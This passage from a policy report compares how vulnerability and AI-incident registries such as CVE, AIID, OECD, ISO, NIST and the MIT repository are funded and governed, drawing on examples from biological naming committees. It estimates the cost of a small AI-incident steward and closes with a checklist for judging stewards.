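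| Subscriptions | MedDRA | High where regulators expect its use | Good if no subscriber pays a large share | Only for non-commercial users |
| Sponsors | AIID's trial | Low until sponsors have renewed at least once | At risk if sponsors influence the content | Yes, though sponsors see data early |
| Grants | AIID's hopes for new projects | Low; most grants end after a few years | Usually good, though funders choose the topics | Usually |
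| Host institution | MIT repository; the zoologists' secretariat | Depends on the host's budget and leadership | Good where academic freedom protects the staff | Yes |

A mixture of funding sources is safer than any one of them, as long as they don't all fail together. Support from a host university, a government grant and a group of sponsors is less likely to end all at once than support from ten sponsors in the same industry, who could all cut spending in the same bad year. AIAAIC's paid membership brings in some money, but it restricts access to the data on harms that many researchers most need.

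### What a modest AI vocabulary would cost

This estimate is for a small steward that gives each AI incident a number, maintains one taxonomy and publishes everything free. It excludes the cost of setting up the organisation. AIID has recently added about 400 incidents a year, so the estimate assumes 600 to allow for growth, plus another 400 submissions that editors reject.

| Task (estimate) | Assumption | Hours a year |
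|---|---|---|
| New incidents | 600, at 3 hours each, including a search for duplicates | 1,800 |
| Rejected submissions | 400, at 30 minutes each | 200 |
| Updates to old records | 600, at 30 minutes each | 300 |
| Classification | Two people classify each new incident separately, at 30 minutes each | 600 |
| Disputes | 30, at 10 hours each | 300 |
| Crosswalks | Six, at 40 hours each | 240 |
| Definitions and categories | One revision a year | 160 |
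| Total | | 3,600 |

The figure for disputes assumes that people contest one new incident in 20. That rate is much higher than for CVE records, but a company accused of harming someone has more reason to object than one whose software has a bug. Two people classify each incident so that the steward can measure how often they agree.

If a full-time editor has 1,600 working hours a year after holidays, training and meetings, the steward needs 2.25 editors. The costs below are assumptions for an organisation in the United States, and the salaries include taxes and benefits.

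| Item (estimate) | Assumption | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Editors | 2.25 posts at $110,000 | $247,500 |
| Software engineer | Half a post at $160,000 | $80,000 |
| Director | Half a post at $150,000 | $75,000 |
| Hosting and software | Heavy automated traffic | $20,000 |
| Legal advice and insurance | Entries include allegations against named companies | $30,000 |
| Accounts and audit | A small non-profit organisation | $15,000 |
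| Meetings | Travel for an unpaid advisory committee | $20,000 |
| Subtotal | | $487,500 |
| Contingency | 10% | $48,750 |
| Total | | $536,250 |

The estimate comes to about $540,000 a year, roughly a third of what CVE received in 2015, its worst year on record. Staff account for more than 80% of the subtotal and hosting for about 4%. Free servers from a cloud company would therefore help little, and the steward would still have to raise money for salaries.

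The total depends heavily on the number of incidents. If that number doubled, along with rejections, updates, classifications and disputes, the steward would need 4.25 editors and about $780,000 a year. If volunteers did half of the original editing, the steward would save about $136,000 but would then depend on people who can leave without notice, as AIID already does to some extent.

The time allowed for each incident is the least certain assumption. A report of one invented court citation might take an hour, while something like the Dutch benefits scandal could take weeks. A steward could replace the guess with a measurement by asking its editors to log their hours for three months.

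Twenty-two sponsors paying $25,000 each would cover the $540,000 budget. If no funder could provide more than 10% of the income, the steward would need at least ten funders, and losing the largest would leave a gap of no more than $54,000. The steward should also build a reserve of about $270,000, enough for six months, before it promises permanent identifiers. The reserve would let it keep recording incidents if a funder's contract were late.

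## Governing the steward

A steward with secure funding can still neglect its vocabulary or run it to suit its funders. People who depend on the vocabulary need to know who can change the rules, who can replace the steward and who will hear an appeal. Even members of CVE's board have struggled to find this out.

### Who controls CVE

The CVE Board votes on the programme's policies. MITRE, which created the Board in 1999, acts as its secretariat and runs the programme from day to day. CISA, the only sponsor, pays MITRE under contract.

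The Board has gained some independence. MITRE (2015) reserved the right to approve new members and remove existing ones. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Board Charter* (2020), members vote on both.

| Matter | Rule in the 2020 charter |
|---|---|
| New members | A member nominates someone from outside their own organisation, and a majority decides |
| Ordinary decisions | A simple majority, if more than half of the eligible members vote |
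| Organisations with several members | One vote between them |
| Removing a member | Two-thirds of the votes cast, if at least half of the Board votes |
| Length of service | No limit for full members; one-year terms for a representative whom the CNAs elect |

The minutes of the CVE Board for August 2026 list 24 members. Three work for CISA and share one vote, which limits the sponsor's formal power. Under the charter, however, a wholly owned subsidiary can count as a separate organisation, so Lisa Olson of Microsoft and Madison Ficorilli of GitHub, which Microsoft owns, may each have a vote. The minutes give no employer for seven members, including Katie Noble of Intel, so an outsider would need other sources to check for conflicts of interest.

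*CVE at a Crossroads* (2025), by Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, criticises the lack of fixed terms for board members. Several members have served since 1999, which preserves experience but can make a board insular. The paper also points out that the United States is the only government with seats on the board. The August 2026 minutes still list no other country's agency. The CNAs have an elected representative, but security teams that use the CVE list do not.

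The Board has some control over the rules for numbering flaws. Its members have insisted that changes to policies they approved need their vote, not just the secretariat's agreement. But they don't control the money or the staff. According to Cybersecurity Dive (2026), Noble told a conference in March 2026 that members had believed they directed the programme until someone told them that "we are simply an advisory panel". Leiserson and colleagues agree that the Board is only advisory, because it isn't a legal entity and can't compel MITRE to do anything.

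One Board member has repeatedly asked to see the contract between CISA and MITRE. According to CSO Online, MITRE refused, citing legal protections, and a freedom of information request went unanswered. Sources quoted in CyberScoop's *Behind the struggle for control of the CVE program* give estimates of CISA's annual spending on the programme that range from $25 million to $60 million. Without seeing the contract, Board members can't tell whether an improvement is slow because MITRE has failed to deliver it or because CISA never ordered it.

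CISA could give MITRE's contract to another organisation, but nobody inside the programme can replace CISA. DiMolfetta reported that supporters were planning to have Congress write the agency's role into law, in which case only Congress could remove it. Americans have some outside oversight through their representatives. In June 2025, two senior House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, to review CVE. Users elsewhere, such as a hospital in Germany, rely on the same list but have no representative in Congress to ask for a review.

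### The argument over CVE's independence

CISA wants to keep a leading role. Nick Andersen, who led the agency's cybersecurity division at the time and later became its acting director, argues in *The Mandate, Mission, and Momentum to lead the CVE Program* that CISA answers to the American people, whereas private stewards would put shareholders ahead of national security. In an accompanying document, quoted in The Record's *Future of CVE Program in limbo*, CISA argues more specifically that software companies have to choose between telling customers about a flaw and keeping quiet to protect their reputations.

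That is a good argument against putting software companies in charge, but it doesn't show that CISA is the right alternative. The CVE Foundation has no shareholders, although its donors might have them. Andersen also calls CISA a "neutral steward", which is hard to reconcile with his emphasis on American national security. Other governments may reasonably want a steward with different priorities.

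Several Board members, speaking anonymously to The Record, replied that the US government is only one of about 470 contributors. US public money had paid for about 2,264 records in the previous six months, or 9.6% of the total. The other contributors all use the central service that CISA pays for, which weakens this argument. But most of them are volunteers, and CISA would have little to run if they left.

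In a statement quoted by The Record, the CVE Foundation argues that CVE should not be "owned or controlled by a single nation" because no single country makes or uses all the software. Its *CISA Statement on CVE* (2025) cites ICANN, the non-profit that manages internet names and addresses, as a precedent. The US government did give up control of that global register without disrupting it, but the handover took from 1998 to 2016. ICANN also collects fees on domain names, while the CVE Program has no comparable income.

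The Foundation and IST disagree about whether governments should have votes. Pete Allor, the Foundation's treasurer, told CyberScoop that governments could contribute money but would get no veto. Nick Leiserson of IST said that governments pose the greatest risk of fragmentation, so they need a role in running the list as well as funding it. Discussions in Europe support Leiserson's view. CSO Online reported early talks about amending the EU's Cyber Resilience Act to refer to an identifier managed by the EU's own agency instead of CVE's. A government without a vote could still pass such a law, and companies selling in its market would have to follow it.

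Leiserson and colleagues propose replacing the present arrangement with a "Global Vulnerability Catalog", which would keep all existing CVE records and numbers. They recommend these structural changes:

- A new legal entity whose board is responsible for the money and supervises the managers.
- A part in governance for other countries, software makers, users, toolmakers and researchers.
- A board of fixed size, with set terms and a written procedure for choosing members.
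- Funding from several governments and philanthropies, with some from industry.
- Annual public reports, and independent audits that cover neutrality as well as security.

National agencies would still do other work, such as warning local companies about attacks. Lord and Zabierek both used to work for CISA, so they know the current system well. Their proposal would reduce CISA's control.

Their plan doesn't settle the hardest question, how to divide the votes. Industry, academics and civil society might get seats on the board or only on an advisory council. They also suggest linking governments' dues either to board seats, which would favour rich countries, or to how often a country appears in the catalogue. The second formula would give governments a reason to want local companies to report fewer flaws.

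### How three groups of biologists vote

Biologists have tried three ways of sharing power over names.

| Body | Who votes | Majority needed | What it does well | Whom it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botanical congress | Botanists who attend, some of whom also carry votes for their institutions | 60% to change the code | Allows open debate and prevents changes by a narrow majority | People who can't travel to a meeting held about every six years |
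| Zoologists' commission (ICZN) | About two dozen elected commissioners | Two-thirds to suspend the rules for a case | Decides cases between congresses and publishes its reasons | Other zoologists, who can comment on a case but not vote |
| Virus committee (ICTV) | About 180 members, including specialists and national representatives | Simple majority | Gives one official answer each year without requiring travel | Most virologists, and the doctors who use their work |

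In Madrid in July 2024, botanists voted on whether to change the names of more than 200 plants, algae and fungi that had names such as *caffra*, which comes from a racial slur against Black people in southern Africa. Gideon Smith and Estrela Figueiredo, who work in South Africa, had proposed changing these to *affra* and similar spellings, which refer to Africa. The coast coral tree, *Erythrina caffra*, would become *Erythrina affra*. The proposal passed by 351 votes to 205, or 63%. The botanists' rules require more than a simple majority, so it would have failed if 18 supporters had voted against it.

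A 60% threshold protects users from rules that change back and forth, but it also makes old mistakes harder to correct. Requiring voters to attend made this worse, because a botanist in southern Africa who wanted to vote on the slur had to get to Spain. Still, any botanist who got there could argue the case in public and vote.

The zoologists' commission took the opposite position in 2023. It said it would not replace accepted names on ethical grounds, because people would disagree about which names were offensive and the changes would cause confusion. The cave beetle *Anophthalmus hitleri* therefore keeps its name. Zoologists who objected could write to the commission, but they couldn't put the question to a vote of their colleagues. The commission does have the advantage of explaining its decisions, so critics know which argument they have to answer.

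The virus committee could change an offensive name within about a year. That speed is useful when a classification is wrong. But the final vote rarely rejects anything, so a virologist who wants to influence the result has to get involved much earlier.

The maintainers of an AI vocabulary could avoid the botanists' travel problem by allowing remote voting. But a large AI company could pack an open online vote by registering hundreds of employees. CVE's rule of one vote per organisation would help, if subsidiaries counted as part of their parent company. None of these systems gives a vote to people outside the profession. That matters more for AI incidents than for species names, because incident records describe harm to people who have their own view of what happened.

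### Who can overrule the AI stewards

The organisations that keep AI lists answer to very different people.

| Steward | Who changes the rules | Who could replace those in charge | Where someone can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database (AIID) | Its editors and a small board | The board | The same editors |
| OECD | Member governments, with advice from experts | Member governments | A national government |
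| ISO | National standards bodies | National standards bodies | A national standards body, which can appeal within ISO |
| NIST | Agency staff, within the administration's policy | The administration or Congress | NIST itself, or a member of Congress |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | The research team | The host universities | The same team |

The AI Incident Database's board has only three voting members, so two can decide a question. One of them, Patrick Hall, is also a leading contributor of incident reports. If a company contested a report Hall had submitted, he would need to stand aside, leaving two people to decide. The database links to its tax filings, which gives its users more financial information than CVE's users get. But its "About" page doesn't give the directors' terms or explain how a director can be removed. The page also still describes Helen Toner, a non-voting emeritus board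 member, as a director of OpenAI. She left that position in November 2023, so a reader checking the database's independence from AI companies could be misled.

OECD members normally decide by consensus, so one government can block a change, which makes sudden changes unlikely. Experts advise on the definitions but don't have the final say. China and India are not OECD members, although India takes part through the Global Partnership on AI. If an automated decision harms an Indian worker, the OECD's monitor might therefore record the incident under definitions that India had little part in writing.

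In ISO, each participating country has one vote, whatever its size. A draft standard needs the support of two-thirds of the participating countries that vote, and fails if more than a quarter of all votes are against it. Most of the experts who write the text are volunteers whose employers pay for their time, which favours large companies over charities and victims' groups. ISO shows its terms and definitions free online but sells the full standards, so a journalist who wants to know which fields an incident report must contain would usually have to buy the document.

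NIST publishes its work free and invites comments from anyone, but a new president can change its priorities. NIST wrote its list of generative AI risks under an order from President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. That July, the Trump administration used its AI Action Plan to tell NIST to remove references to misinformation from its AI risk framework. Misinformation is part of "information integrity", one of the twelve risks on NIST's list. Companies that built their own categories on that list therefore have to consider that NIST could drop a risk after an election, even if the problem is getting worse.

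A government agency has inspectors who can investigate it without its permission. ITIF's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for Growing Cyber Risks* (2026) describes a report by the Commerce Department's inspector general that found serious operational and governance failures in NIST's database of software flaws. The inspector general directed NIST to produce a plan to fix those failures. Nobody has equivalent power over AIID or the MIT repository.

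The MIT project, with its core team of eight, is more vulnerable to staff changes, and the university could lose interest if the leading researchers moved elsewhere. Its open licence is the best protection, because another group could copy the data and continue the work. AIID's users can also download all of its records. But a group that copies the records doesn't gain the editors' experience or the right to use a trusted name.

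### When developers judge their own failures

AI developers have the logs, know how their systems work and are usually the only people who can fix them. A steward that excluded developers would publish worse records. But they have reasons to avoid entries that could lead to lawsuits or lost sales, and they can do so at three points.

A developer that issues identifiers can decline to issue one. CVE Program (2025) reports that 128 CNAs had published no new records in the year to 24 February 2025, and 81 of these had been CNAs for more than a year. They may have had no flaws to report or may have fixed flaws without telling anyone, and the number alone isn't enough to tell which.

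A developer can also choose a category that shifts blame away from itself. If a chatbot invents a court case and a lawyer cites it in a filing, the developer might classify the incident as "overreliance by the user" rather than "hallucination". Both categories are defensible, so bias is hard to prove in any one case. A steward could look for it by comparing the developer's classifications with independent annotators' classifications of the same incidents.

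Control over definitions has the largest effect because one definition can exclude thousands of cases. OpenAI, for example, decided that jailbreaks fell outside its policy for CVE numbers, so it no longer had to refuse them one by one. The company had a reasonable technical argument, but it was also deciding which of its own failures would get a public number.

Stewards have three main safeguards, and CVE's experience shows the limits of each. The first is an appeal to someone outside the company. In the curl case, MITRE took 134 days to agree with the developers that a bug didn't need a CVE number. That wait is tolerable for a minor bug, but not when a chatbot is still giving dangerous advice. An appeals panel for AI incidents would need a deadline, and the entry should stay public, marked as disputed, until the panel decides.

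A steward can also authorise outside issuers to number an incident without the company's consent, as CVE does through its CNAs of last resort. But outsiders have interests too. Security researchers want credit for discoveries, and companies that sell protection against AI risks benefit when there seem to be more risks. Outside issuers should therefore have to disclose who pays them and meet the same standard of evidence as developers.

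The remaining safeguard is to publish the reasons for refusals. CVE keeps no record of refusals, so nobody can count them or compare them across companies. The steward of an AI list could require each issuer to publish how many requests it refused and on what grounds. The steward could delay the details of an unfixed flaw while still publishing the totals. If one developer refused 60% of requests and its competitors refused 20%, the steward would know which decisions to examine, though the difference wouldn't prove bad faith.

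### A checklist for judging a steward

A "no" to any of these questions is a reason to ask for changes before depending on a vocabulary.

| Question | The failure behind it |
|---|---|
| Can the board replace the organisation that does the work? | The CVE Board can only advise MITRE |
| Can board members read the contracts and accounts? | MITRE refused to show a Board member its contract with CISA |
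| Do board members serve fixed terms and publish up-to-date affiliations? | Some CVE Board members have served since 1999; AIID's page lists a position that Toner left in 2023 |
| Do the people who use the list have a vote? | CNAs elect a representative to the CVE Board, but security teams don't |
| Can people vote without travelling? | Botanists had to go to Madrid to vote on a slur from southern Africa |
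| Would the categories survive a change of government? | The White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation |
| Can an outsider number a failure that the developer won't? | OpenAI's policy excludes jailbreaks from CVE numbering |
| Do appeals have a deadline? | MITRE took 134 days to settle the curl dispute |
| Does the steward publish refusals, with reasons? | CVE has no record of flaws that a CNA declined to number |
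| Could another group take over the records? | The MIT repository depends on a core team of eight |
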